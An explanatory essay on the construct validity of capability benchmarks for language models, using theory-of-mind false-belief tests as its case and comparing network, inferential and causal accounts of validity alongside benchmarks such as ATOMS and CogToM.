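# Construct Validity of Capability Tests for Language Models: Theory of Mind as the Test Case

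## What a test of a language model's ability consists of

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a test score as a measure of an ability or trait that nobody can observe directly. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers have long inferred traits such as intelligence and anxiety from written answers. Researchers now do the same with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They ask a model questions, count the right answers, and conclude that it can or cannot reason, plan, or work out what another person believes, which psychologists call theory of mind. Theory of mind is a good test case because its tests come from child psychology, and psychologists were arguing over what they measure long before anyone gave them to a machine.

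### From probabilities to a score

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. One common method splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model then computes $P(t_{n+1} \mid t_1, \dots, t_n)$, the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens so far. After "She put the key in the", the token "lock" might get a high probability, "drawer" a lower one and "soup" almost none. To produce a whole answer, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating until the answer is complete. The choice usually involves some chance, so the same question can get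 different answers on different runs.

Developers train the network to predict the next token across enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and correct the adjustable values where its predictions are off. A later round of training, instruction tuning, uses examples of instructions and suitable responses. Without it, a model might well continue a question with more questions. Many recent models also generate intermediate steps before they give an answer. Nobody writes a component for arithmetic or for reasoning about other people's beliefs at any stage. If a model has such an ability, it is a by-product of learning to predict text. Researchers test for abilities because, as Keller and Eisenmann point out, the training objective, the data and the design of the network are not enough to predict which ones will appear.

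A prompt is the text given to the model. An item is a single question or passage together with a scoring rule, which defines what counts as correct. For example, "What is 17 × 6? Answer with a number only" becomes an item when paired with a rule that gives one point for "102" and zero for anything else. Under that rule, a model that answers "one hundred and two" scores zero, though its arithmetic is correct. A different rule could ignore the written answer and give the point if the model assigns "102" a higher probability than some wrong alternative. The same model can do well under one rule and badly under the other.

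A benchmark is a collection of items with a standard scoring method, usually the percentage answered correctly. Developers use these scores to track progress, and models have tended to approach the maximum quickly. Keller and Eisenmann recount how BERT, an early relative of today's models, soon scored close to 100% on two well-known tests of question-answering and language understanding, and how newer models then did the same on the harder tests that replaced them. They take this as clear evidence of a jump in what the models can solve, but say that how to interpret it as evidence about the cognition behind the answers is still highly disputed.

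### Constructs, validity and reliability

A benchmark score records how many items a model answered correctly. Concluding from a score of 75% that the model can reason requires a theory connecting the answers to reasoning, because the test recorded only the answers. Psychologists call a trait or ability like reasoning a construct because they cannot observe it directly and have to infer it from behaviour. Reading comprehension, shyness and theory of mind are also constructs. Construct validity concerns whether a score justifies a conclusion about the construct. On most accounts (there are rival theories), it is a property of a particular interpretation of the score more than of the test itself.

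Reliability is the consistency of scores across repetitions, wordings and samples of items. A test can be reliable without being valid. If someone who weighs 70 kilograms steps on a bathroom scale three times and it shows 74 each time, the scale is perfectly reliable but wrong, and further repetition will not reveal the error. Validity does require some reliability, however. If the readings had been 62, 81 and 70, no single reading would support any claim about the person's weight.

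A faulty scale that always adds four kilograms will still correctly show that its owner has lost two since last month. The scale can be trusted for changes in weight but not for weight itself, so it makes little sense to call a test valid without saying for what. Similarly, a language model benchmark might rank two models correctly and still be a poor guide to whether either of them has the ability in the benchmark's title.

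A test of theory of mind is also harder to validate than a scale. The scale's owner can check it with a 20-kilogram sack of cement, but nobody has a known quantity of theory of mind to check the test against. Researchers therefore have to validate the test indirectly, by comparing its results with predictions from the theory of the construct.

### A chimpanzee, a puppet show and the false belief

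The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) describes theory of mind as the everyday ability to understand how beliefs, desires and intentions shape what people do. For example, someone who sees a woman rummaging through her purse might think that she wants her phone and believes it is in there. The term comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have this ability. They defined having a theory of mind as attributing mental states to oneself and to others. They called this a theory because mental states are not directly observable and because a system of inferences about them can be used to predict behaviour.

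Their subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee with a long history of laboratory training. They showed her four thirty-second videotapes of a human actor in a cage trying to get bananas that were out of reach, and froze each tape near the end. Sarah then chose between two photographs, only one of which showed a solution, such as the actor stepping onto a box. The trainer left the room while she chose, to avoid giving her cues. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on the problem in which the actor had to take heavy cement blocks out of a box before moving it.

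Premack and Woodruff interpreted Sarah's impressive score cautiously. They could rule out that she was simply matching objects in the photograph to objects on the screen, because every tape contained all of the objects, but they could not rule out two other explanations. Sarah had reached for things and climbed on things all her life, so she might have been picking the photograph that completed a familiar sequence. Or she might have chosen what she herself would do in the cage, without thinking about what the actor knew. They conceded that they could not decide between these explanations and their own from this experiment, and proposed further experiments that might settle it. The familiar-sequence explanation is, if anything, a greater concern with a language model than with a chimpanzee, because developers train the model to complete sequences.

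Several commentators on the article saw a more general difficulty, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett in *Beliefs about Beliefs* (1978), a short reply in the same journal. Bloom and German (2000) explain it in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*. Suppose an observer knows that there is chocolate in a basket and sees a hungry person looking for food. The observer correctly predicts that the person will go to the basket. The observer could have predicted this just by knowing where the chocolate is, without attributing a belief to anyone. When people's beliefs are true, predictions based on their beliefs match predictions based on the facts, so a correct answer does not show which the observer used.

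A test can separate predictions based on the facts from predictions based on a person's belief only if that person is mistaken. If the chocolate has been moved from the basket to a box and the hungry person does not know it, an observer who relies on the facts will predict that the person looks in the box. An observer who says "basket" has apparently used the person's belief.

Dennett got the idea from an Italian puppet show in 1964, according to *An Intellectualist Fossil*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Neurodiving on which he was a guest. He also concluded from the show that the tests should not rely on verbal questions, because the answers would be impossible to interpret, and that experimenters should watch for spontaneous behaviour such as laughter at the right moment. Psychologists mostly passed over this second conclusion.

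### The two classic tasks

In 1983 the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned the argument into an experiment for children, the unexpected-transfer task. In its best-known story, as *Pragmatics in the False-Belief Task* retells it, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in the green cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it somewhere else. The experimenter then asks the child where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he comes back. Children who answer according to Maxi's belief point to the green cupboard, while those who go by the facts point to where the chocolate is now.

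Wimmer and Perner told two such stories to children between three and nine. According to their abstract, which PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* reproduces, none of the three-to-four-year-olds pointed to the original place both times, compared with 57% of those between four and six and 86% of those between six and nine. Forgetting does not explain much of this, since children in the middle group had lost track of the original place in only about 20% of the cases where they went wrong. Later in the stories, the character wanted either to tell a friend where the object was or to trick a rival. Children who had understood his mistake said, 85% of the time, that he would send the friend to the original place and the rival to the other one, where the object actually was. This is harder to get right by luck, and it suggests that the children were using his false belief to work out what else he would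 do.

Two years later, *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985) adapted the task for children with autism. In this simpler version, a doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. Another doll, Anne, moves the marble to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look when she returns, and the right answer is the basket. Children with autism had much more trouble with this than other children of the same mental age. The Sally-Anne story became the standard form of the test.

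The other classic test is the unexpected-contents task. An experimenter shows a child a tube of Smarties sweets, and the child says that there are Smarties inside. The experimenter then opens it to reveal a pencil, and asks either what another person who has not looked inside will think is in the tube, or what the child thought before it was opened. Young children tend to say "a pencil" to either question, even though they said "Smarties" themselves a moment earlier. The usual source for the task is Perner, Leekam and Wimmer (1987), *Three-year-olds' difficulty with false belief*, which tested whether the failures had a simpler explanation than a missing concept of false belief. The children might have forgotten the facts, not known what people normally expect to find in such a container, or misunderstood the question. Younger three-year-olds still had difficulty when the experimenters guarded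 against all three.

With both tasks, the pattern of errors matters as much as the number of errors. A child who guessed between two places would be right about half the time. The OECS entry notes that younger children do worse than that, because they consistently choose the place where the object really is. Older children are consistently right, and studies from many countries find the same change, typically in the preschool years.

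Both tasks are easy to put into text, which is a large part of their appeal to language model researchers. An unexpected-contents item might read: "A bag is full of popcorn, but its label says 'chocolate'. Leah has never seen the bag before and cannot see into it. She reads the label. Leah believes that the bag is full of …" A model gets a point for "chocolate" and none for "popcorn". *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024), for example, used twenty items of this kind and twenty unexpected-transfer items, all from an earlier study by the psychologist Michal Kosinski. Maxi's audience watched an object move, whereas a model gets a written description and a question about it. A purely written item consists entirely of the kind of verbal question that Dennett had advised against.

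### What the passes leave open

*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) surveyed 58 papers and found that most research on theory of mind in machines has used these two tasks. Models pass many of the tests. In Kosinski's study, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, solved 75% of the false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-old children do. Kosinski concluded that either theory of mind had emerged in the model unintentionally, or the classic tasks do not measure theory of mind even in people. Other researchers accept neither explanation, and point to small changes in the stories that made models fail.

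More testing has not settled whether language models have theory of mind. Hu, Sosa and Ullman observe in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) that new models and benchmarks are appearing at a growing rate, but the assessments have not converged. They attribute this partly to disagreement among researchers about what it would mean for a model to "have" the ability. Sahin, Webb and Frankland, in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (November 2026), treat success on classic false-belief tasks as established but say it is unclear how the models achieve it. A model could get the same percentage correct by using machinery specifically for reasoning about other minds, by memorising how such stories go, or by relying on some more general computation that happens to give the right answer.

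A user who takes a high score at face value may count on a chatbot to notice that a frightened patient has misunderstood a diagnosis, even though the test covered only questions about chocolate in cupboards. A scientist may base a theory of human thought on a model that reaches its answers differently from people. Scores that are too high or too low can also mislead regulators. Deceiving someone on purpose requires understanding that others can hold false beliefs, so a model that fails the test for irrelevant reasons may look safer than it is.

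## Three accounts of what makes a test valid

Suppose a company announces that its model passed a false-belief test and therefore has theory of mind. Whether that follows depends on the test and on what makes any test valid, which psychologists have disagreed about for decades. On the network account, the company has to show that the model's scores fit a web of predictions about theory of mind. On the inferential account, it has to defend each step from the model's answers to the conclusion that the model has theory of mind. On the causal account, the model has to have theory of mind, and that has to have produced its answers.

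### A web of predictions

Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to settle what publishers should investigate before they release a psychological test. Two methods were already familiar. A tester can compare scores with an outcome that matters, called a criterion. For example, an employer who doesn't care about block manipulation itself may use a block test because it may predict how well applicants do the job. Or a tester can define a body of material and draw the items from it, as a teacher does when making a spelling test from a word list. Neither method works well for anxiety, because no single outcome counts as anxiety and nobody has a complete list of anxious behaviour to draw from. Cronbach and Meehl, who had both sat on the committee, explained what a tester can do instead in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955).

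Cronbach and Meehl proposed that a construct gets its meaning from the laws it appears in. They called a connected set of such laws a nomological network (*nomos* is Greek for law), and they used "law" loosely enough to include statistical tendencies. A law can connect observable things to each other, a construct to observations, or one construct to another. A network for anxiety might include the laws that anxious people sweat more when threatened and that anxiety interferes with concentration. At least some of the laws have to involve observations, since otherwise no result could count against the theory. Cronbach and Meehl admitted that psychology's networks were sketchy and its constructs therefore vague, writing that "we do not yet know precisely what anxiety is".

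They illustrate the method with an invented test called X. Students' scores on X have a correlation of 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures always rise together at a constant rate, and 0 means that they show no such tendency.) A tester who only wants to predict sweaty palms has nothing left to interpret. If the tester says that X measures proneness to anxiety, someone can reply that it might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat at the news too. Other results help decide between the two. X correlates 0.45 with how tense the students seem to their fraternity brothers, and 0.68 with an established anxiety questionnaire. It has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, and because a measure of ambition should correlate with both, it is fairly safe to reject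 ambition.

The model's pass is one observation, and the company still has to write down the network that links it to theory of mind. A plausible network would include the predictions that a model with theory of mind also solves unexpected-contents stories and can say where a mistaken Maxi would send a friend to look for the chocolate. It would also list things that should have little to do with the score, such as story length. Cronbach and Meehl give more weight to successful predictions about very different kinds of behaviour than to predictions about similar ones, so passing another hundred stories about cupboards would add little support.

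The company would also have to say what it means by theory of mind. Cronbach and Meehl imagine two psychologists, one who uses "aggressiveness" to mean open attacks on other people and another who also includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not. Similarly, someone who defines theory of mind as predicting what people will do may accept a score that a colleague finds unconvincing, because the colleague also expects the model to act sensibly on its predictions.

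A network also offers a way to validate a test when there is no known quantity of theory of mind to check it against. Temperature had no standard at first either, except how hot things felt. The mercury thermometer roughly agreed with touch but gave more regular results. Different observers got the same reading, and samples of one material melted at nearly the same point. Eventually the kinetic theory explained why mercury expands with heat. By then, when touch and the thermometer disagreed, people trusted the thermometer. Cronbach and Meehl saw the same reversal in intelligence testing, where psychologists first valued Binet's scale because it agreed with schoolteachers and later used its scores to question what teachers said. People's impressions of whether a chatbot understands them could likewise serve as a first rough check on a theory of mind test, which might later be used to correct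 those impressions.

### From the answer to the decision

Samuel Messick of the Educational Testing Service kept the network but widened what validity covers. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), which restates a view from his 1989 handbook chapter, defines validity as an overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions based on scores. Scores depend on the test-takers and the setting as well as the items, so whether their meaning carries over to a new group is always an open question. Evidence about what the Sally-Anne story measures in four-year-olds therefore does not settle what it measures in a language model.

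Messick describes two main threats to validity and thinks that every assessment suffers from both. Construct underrepresentation means that a test leaves out important parts of the construct. A false-belief test, for example, provides little evidence of how well a model understands desires or intentions. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something other than the construct affects the scores. It can make a test too hard, as when a history exam requires unusually good reading, or too easy, as when some pupils taking a reading test already know the passage. What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct. Skill at explaining mathematics might be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of the broader "mathematical power" that an American teachers' organisation wanted schools to develop.

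Messick asks for much more evidence than correlations with other tests. Items should cover the construct, and researchers should check that people use the mental processes the items are supposed to call on. The scoring should also suit the construct. On a test with equal numbers of unexpected-transfer and unexpected-contents stories, a model that solves all of the first kind and none of the second scores 50%, and so does a model that solves half of each. Giving both models the same score makes sense only if strength in one kind of story can make up for weakness in the other.

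The consequences of testing are the most controversial part of Messick's account. Messick counts harm from a test's use against its validity only when the harm comes from a fault in the measurement. Suppose a hospital rejects a model because it failed a false-belief test. If the model does misjudge what patients believe, any loss to the patients is a matter for hospital policy. If the model failed because it misread an unusual phrase in the stories, the loss counts against the hospital's interpretation of the score.

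Messick's account gives a tester a great deal to check and little guidance on where to start. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, recommends writing the claim out as an argument, with every inference and assumption between the test-taker's responses and the final conclusion, and then judging how plausible each one is. In Kane's approach the usual inferences are scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. For the company's model they might go like this:

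1. Scoring: the model's written answers earn 38 points out of 40. This assumes that the scoring rule gives points to correct answers and to nothing else.
2. Generalisation: the model would do about as well on other stories of the same kind. This assumes that the forty stories are a fair sample and that rewording them would make little difference.
3. Extrapolation: the model has theory of mind, or will keep track of what real people believe in conversation. This needs a theory of what the stories have in common with conversations.
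4. Decision: the hospital should let the model talk to patients. This needs evidence about benefits and harms.

The company's claim appears only at the extrapolation step, and support for the first two steps does not count as support for that claim. Kane notes that ambitious claims are usually more useful than modest ones but need more support. A company that said only "our model answers unexpected-transfer stories correctly" could stop after generalisation. Kane also distinguishes interpreting a score from using it. Showing that a score measures theory of mind would not show that the hospital should use the model, and a good reason to keep the model away from patients would not show that it lacks theory of mind.

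### A cause behind the answers

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, thought that accounts of validity had become much too complicated. They defined a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A bathroom scale is valid for weight because people have weight and heavier people compress the spring further. On this definition, the mercury thermometer was valid before anyone had a kinetic theory to explain it, since validity depends on what produces the readings, not on what anyone knows about them.

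On this view, correlations cannot show that a test is valid. Among primary school children, shoe size correlates substantially with reading ability because both increase with age. It would presumably correlate with vocabulary and arithmetic too, as a reading test does. But reading ability has no effect on shoe size, so shoe size is not a measure of reading ability. Borsboom and colleagues conclude that validation research should study the processes by which an attribute affects test scores, instead of concentrating on how the attribute relates to other attributes.

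The company's claim could then fail in two ways, even if the model's score were perfect. The model might have nothing that deserves to be called theory of mind, or it might have theory of mind but produce its answers some other way, such as by recalling how Sally-Anne stories end.

The definition is also less demanding than it looks, since it allows a valid test to be consistently wrong. The scale that always adds four kilograms satisfies both conditions because differences in weight still cause differences in the reading. Likewise, a false-belief test could be valid even if the company couldn't use it to determine how high a score a model needs to "have" theory of mind.

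### Freiesleben's argument for networks

Researchers who test language models have to choose among these accounts, or combine them. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that the network account suits current research best. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The causal account requires researchers to show that an ability exists in the model and causes its scores. For complex abilities they cannot yet do this, and it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as opposed to behaving as if it did.
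2. Refusing to speak of abilities in models would be too restrictive, because such language helps people describe and predict what models do.
3. The inferential account avoids the question of existence, but it concentrates on what follows from a score and gives little help in working out what is being measured.
4. A network gives an ability a meaning through its relations to tasks and to other abilities, without assuming that it exists as a component of the model.
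5. Researchers still disagree about what abilities such as reasoning amount to in a language model, so clarifying their meaning should come first.

One objection to Premise 1 is that researchers can look inside models for the mechanisms behind their answers. Freiesleben responds that they have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as facts about Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge or addition. This describes the current state of research, so new findings could quickly weaken the premise. A defender of the causal account could also say that an ability in a model is just the corresponding behaviour, but success on theory-of-mind tasks does not cause success on reasoning tasks. Freiesleben points out that without causes, only statistical relations remain, which is more or less the network account.

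Freiesleben turns the account into a four-step procedure, using reasoning as the example. In the first step, researchers write down the network before they write any test. Freiesleben takes one from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a widely accepted three-level model of human mental abilities. The bottom level contains narrow tasks such as continuing a sequence. The middle level contains broad abilities, including reasoning and working memory, which is the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. The top level is a general factor, *g*, which explains why people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Freiesleben's simplified network predicts that reasoning scores should rise with working memory and be unrelated to emotional intelligence.

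Benchmarks for the separate tasks come next. An item for sequence continuation might ask for the next number after 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, and count any answer except 21 as an error. The items have to represent the task, and the models must not have seen them in training. Benchmarks built by different people for the same task should give similar results. Anyone who plans to use the scores to choose a model for filling in tax forms should check that the scores predict how well models fill them in.

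In the third step, researchers combine the task scores into a weighted average for reasoning, do the same for the neighbouring abilities, and check whether these averages correlate across many models as predicted. In the last step, they revise the benchmarks or the network if any predictions fail, then try again. For instance, some studies suggest that models can be very good at reasoning and very poor at working memory, which does not fit CHC. If the predictions hold, the researchers can say that the benchmark measures reasoning relative to this network.

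The phrase "relative to this network" makes the conclusion weaker than the company's claim. The conclusion is only that the model's scores are related in the way the theory predicts, whereas someone who hears "the model can reason" may take it as a claim about what goes on inside the model. Freiesleben's difficulty with the causal account suggests that this stronger claim is hard to establish, but it does not show that Borsboom and colleagues are wrong about what the claim would require. The weaker conclusion could still be useful, because a person who hears that a model can reason will expect it to be good at many related things, and a network makes those expectations explicit enough to check.

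### Does a human network fit a model?

CHC is a theory of human cognitive abilities, and Freiesleben acknowledges that it may not apply to systems as different from people as language models. The argument for starting with CHC is that people will interpret the word "reasoning" as they would for a human, so the technical meaning should stay close to the ordinary one. Researchers can revise the network later if models turn out to be different.

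This is a reasonable starting point, but if *g* raises all the abilities together, it is odd to expect no relation between reasoning and emotional intelligence, as the example does. The problem may be worse for language models. Larger and better-trained models tend to be better at almost everything, so scores for the two abilities will probably rise together across models, whatever the benchmarks measure. For the same reason, a positive correlation with working memory would be weak evidence that the reasoning benchmark measures reasoning.

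Theory of mind is a harder case than reasoning. It has no settled place among CHC's broad abilities, so researchers would have to assemble much of the network themselves. The well-known findings about age and autism would help little, since these categories don't apply to language models. The findings that carry over most easily are about how answers relate to each other, such as the link between knowing that Maxi is mistaken and knowing how he would try to deceive a rival.

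When a prediction from a borrowed network fails, researchers have to decide what to blame. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem, after Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine, who argued that scientists always test a hypothesis together with other assumptions, so a failure does not show which one was false. In 1955, Cronbach and Meehl listed three possible explanations for a failed prediction: the test does not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or the experiment was a poor one. They said that researchers cannot use the link between test and theory until they change one of the two, and that choosing which to change is a gamble. It makes sense to give up the test if a great deal of evidence supports the theory, and to change the theory if the test has the better record.

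Freiesleben would usually blame the benchmark first, because machine learning researchers are only beginning to validate their tests properly. He may be right about the benchmarks, but the strong evidence for CHC comes from people, and it is in doubt whether CHC also describes models. A researcher who always blames the benchmark could keep rewriting tests until they fitted the human theory, and would never find out whether models are organised differently. Cronbach and Meehl's rule about the evidence behind the test and the theory does not favour CHC in this way when the test-takers are models.

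Researchers can make the choice less arbitrary. If several teams build working-memory benchmarks independently and the results all depart from CHC in the same direction, the fault is more likely to lie in the theory than in the benchmarks. Cronbach and Meehl also insist that anyone who changes the theory to fit surprising results must then test it on new data. Otherwise a researcher could keep any theory by revising it after every failure.

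Borsboom and colleagues have a more basic objection, which Freiesleben quotes: "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size." Freiesleben concedes that a good fit does not prove that a cause exists, but argues that it is at least necessary, because if abilities have a causal structure, that structure should produce systematic correlations. Even if they have none, a good fit gives researchers some justification for using the vocabulary of human psychology. "Necessary" is slightly too strong, because two tests of the same construct can correlate weakly. Cronbach and Meehl describe a case in which this happens because a second attribute raises scores on one test and lowers them on the other. The shoe-size example shows the opposite failure, a good correlation without the right cause. A good fit is therefore worth having, but some general improvement in the models could still explain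 all the scores.

Borsboom and colleagues also doubt that a network can determine what a psychological term refers to. Freiesleben answers that psychologists' networks have been thin because it is hard to get the same people to take dozens of tests, but a researcher can give a language model as many tests as needed. This is an advantage, but difficulty may not be the only reason networks have been thin. Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to use a network to quantify construct validity, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. Running more tests will not help much unless researchers first commit to predictions.

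### Is the inferential account too broad?

Freiesleben repeats a complaint that Borsboom and others have made about Messick's account. If validity includes the ethics and consequences of using a test as well as the meaning of its scores, it is hard to say where anyone has established it. Messick replies that values were always part of testing and that his broader account only makes them explicit. The label "theory of mind" supports his point, since it suggests that a model understands people, and buyers may act on that. Kane's separation of interpretations from uses also answers part of the complaint, because it lets a psychologist examine the company's claim about theory of mind without first deciding what the hospital ought to do.

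Inferential theorists can partly answer the charge that their account does not say what the construct means. Freiesleben notes that Kane expects claims about theoretical constructs to rest on nomological networks, and Messick treats the consequences of testing as part of the network. On their view, a claim about theory of mind already needs a network at the extrapolation step. Freiesleben and the inferential theorists therefore disagree mainly about which work should come first.

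Freiesleben classes most recent frameworks for AI benchmarks as inferential, including one by Freiesleben and Sebastian Zezulka, *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025). That framework deals with narrower targets such as weather forecasting, where there is less need for a theory of what the score means because a forecast can be compared with an observable outcome. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), by Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues, proposes a validity-centred inferential framework that uses nomological networks to deal with more complex constructs. Theory of mind is much closer to those constructs than to weather forecasting.

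### What evidence the company would need

On the network account, the company would publish its predictions about theory of mind, including what should be unrelated to it, and then test many models on a wide range of tasks. Cronbach and Meehl report the idea that when coaching raises pupils' test scores, the change reflects something real if their intellectual work at school also improves, but the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning if only the scores improve. The company could apply this idea by training a model on false-belief stories and checking whether it also gets better at noticing what its users have misunderstood.

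On the inferential account, the evidence the company needed would depend on what it wanted to claim. To make a claim about the model's performance on false-belief stories, it would need sound scoring and similar results on new stories. To sell the model to a hospital, it would need to show how well the model deals with patients' mistaken beliefs and what happens when the model gets them wrong. The company might be able to justify that use without settling whether the model has theory of mind.

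On the causal account, the company would have to find whatever in the model tracks Maxi's belief, change it while leaving the rest of the story alone, and see whether the answer changes. If the change should make Maxi expect the chocolate somewhere else but the model still answers "green cupboard", something other than the supposed belief-tracking is producing the answer, even if the scores fit the network well.

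## From a definition of theory of mind to a scored test item

To score a model on theory of mind, researchers first have to turn the idea into stories, questions and a rule for marking the answers, a process called operationalisation. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim. In GSM8K, a popular mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is solving primary-school word problems, and the metric is the share of answers that exactly match the correct one. A finer division is useful for theory of mind because a test can go wrong in a different way at each step.

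| Step | Example | Characteristic threat |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Attributing mental states to others | Researchers mean different things by the same term |
| Component | Beliefs | The test leaves out other important parts |
| Paradigm | Unexpected transfer | An acted scene changes its meaning as text |
| Item template | A book moves from a box to a basket | The stories are too alike to stand for the rest |
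| Controls | The book's owner watches the move | Without them, a fixed habit earns points |
| Response format | Completing a sentence | The format requires a skill of its own |
| Scoring | Comparing the probabilities of two words | The rule marks good answers wrong or bad ones right |
| Total score | Percentage correct | The average hides opposite patterns |
| Claim | "The model has theory of mind" | The claim goes further than the items do |

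### Matching answers or matching computations

Hu and colleagues think much of the disagreement about language models comes from two different standards for having theory of mind. Under the behaviour-matching standard, a model has theory of mind if it gives the answers people give. Under the computation-matching standard, it must also reach those answers by the kind of computation people use.

They put the difference in symbols. Suppose a person sees an action *A*, such as Maxi walking to the green cupboard, and infers a mental state *M*, such as his belief that the chocolate is there. If *f* is the person's method of inferring *M* from *A*, then *M* = *f*(*A*). A model uses its own method, *f′*, and produces *M′* = *f′*(*A*). Behaviour-matching requires only that *M′* = *M*, while computation-matching requires that *f′* = *f*.

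Suppose a program answers multiplication questions by looking up products in a stored table. It gives 56 for 7 × 8, as a person would, but fails on any pair missing from the table. After each failure, its owner adds the missing product, so the program answers more and more questions correctly without ever multiplying anything. It is getting better at multiplication under behaviour-matching but not under computation-matching.

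Hu and colleagues prefer computation-matching, but that standard is hard to apply. They concede that people sometimes use lookup tables too, and most adults probably answer 7 × 8 from memory. Psychologists also disagree about what people compute when they attribute a belief. People may have a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions, and use it to infer the beliefs and desires behind an action. They may imagine what they would do in the other person's place, or infer a mental state directly from visible features of behaviour. Anyone who requires a model to use the human computation has to specify which of these it is and how closely the model must match it.

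Behaviour-matching is easier to apply, but the lookup table could meet that standard. The choice of standard also affects how to read conflicting results. According to Hu and colleagues, studies that find theory of mind in models mostly show that the models' answers match human answers, while studies that find none mostly alter the stories to show that the models' method differs. Both groups of studies may be right, because a model can give human answers to the standard stories and still use a different method.

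### Which parts of theory of mind to test

Premack and Woodruff's definition covers mental states in general, and no single story tests them all. Beaudoin, Leblanc and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Review and Inventory of Theory of Mind Measures for Young Children*, collected 220 tests from 830 studies that included children under six. They sorted the tests into seven categories and 39 narrower abilities, a classification they called Abilities in Theory of Mind Space (ATOMS). Twenty-five of the tests cover several categories.

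| Category | Example of an ability | Tests | Share of studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | Knowing that people can hide what they feel | 37 | 23.9% |
| Desires | Knowing that two people can want different things | 26 | 21.4% |
| Intentions | Knowing that the same result can come from different intentions | 16 | 4.3% |
| Percepts | Working out what someone else can see | 26 | 11.7% |
| Knowledge | Realising that someone who has not looked may not know | 25 | 19.6% |
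| Beliefs | Realising that someone is wrong about where an object is | 49 | 75.5% |
| Non-literal communication | Recognising a white lie or a sarcastic remark | 16 | 3.6% |

Three-quarters of the studies used a test of belief, though such tests make up less than a quarter of the inventory. In *Rethinking Theory of Mind Benchmarks for LLMs*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) mistakenly give 75.5% as the share of tests that deal only with beliefs. The correct reading is more awkward for the field, because psychologists had already invented tests for the other parts of theory of mind and most studies didn't use them.

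Wang and colleagues are right that language model researchers inherited the imbalance, so many of their benchmarks suffer from what Messick calls construct underrepresentation.

ATOMS is good for spotting such gaps, but Beaudoin and colleagues made it by sorting existing tests, not by deriving it from a theory of what theory of mind consists of. For example, working out what another person can hear has its own entry in the inventory because of one test in one study. That ability might be unimportant, or psychologists might have neglected it, and we can't tell which from the inventory.

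The boundaries between categories are also partly a matter of convenience. In one task, Ella the elephant is pleased to see a can of her favourite drink, not knowing that someone has replaced the contents with a drink she dislikes. The child needs to understand a belief, a desire and an emotion, but Beaudoin and colleagues classified the task under beliefs. For only ten of the 220 tests did they find formal analyses of internal structure, which check whether a test's items group together as its designers intended. So there is little evidence yet that the seven categories are seven separate abilities.

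### Whether more paradigms make a better measure

In *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) try to solve the coverage problem with a much broader benchmark. CogToM has 46 paradigms and 8,513 items, in Chinese and English. Most of the paradigms come from psychology, but the team invented four. One of these, inspired by the fable of the blind men and the elephant, tests whether a model realises that someone who relies on a single sense can misjudge an object.

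For most paradigms, the researchers wrote five to ten sets of questions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 generated many more from these. Pairs of trained graduate students then answered the questions independently. The team gave each four-option question to 22 models five times, with the options in different orders, so that a model that tends to pick the first option would gain no advantage.

The results support testing a broad range of paradigms. On paradigms that earlier benchmarks included, average accuracy on most questions was between 90% and 100%, which leaves little room to tell good models apart. The new paradigms were harder and more varied. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on questions about hidden emotions but only 62% on the see-know task, which tests whether someone who has not looked at something can know about it. Children usually master the see-know task before hidden emotions. Qwen-7B-Chat, a small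 model from 2023, departed even further from the order in which children learn, scoring 5% on the task they master earliest, about differing tastes in food, and 71% on hidden emotions.

Tong and colleagues suggest that models acquire a "simulated" theory of mind from patterns in language, without the grounding in perception that children have. The unusual order in which models learn is some evidence that they learn differently from children. This difference matters more if the standard is computation-matching than if it is behaviour-matching, because a model that eventually gets everything right meets the behavioural standard regardless of the order in which it learned.

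Models scored lowest on percepts, with a median of about 20%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the models were probably making some systematic mistake. But GPT-5.1 could not write usable new items for the Spatial Construction Task, which tests whether a model can imagine a scene from another person's position. The researchers instead had a program swap different objects into five example scenes, so the resulting items all test the same few layouts.

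GPT-5.1 also took the test it had helped write. When its answer differed from the annotators', the researchers reviewed the question and revised or discarded it. This is a sensible way to find badly written questions, but it may also have removed sound questions that GPT-5.1 got wrong, which would have raised its score.

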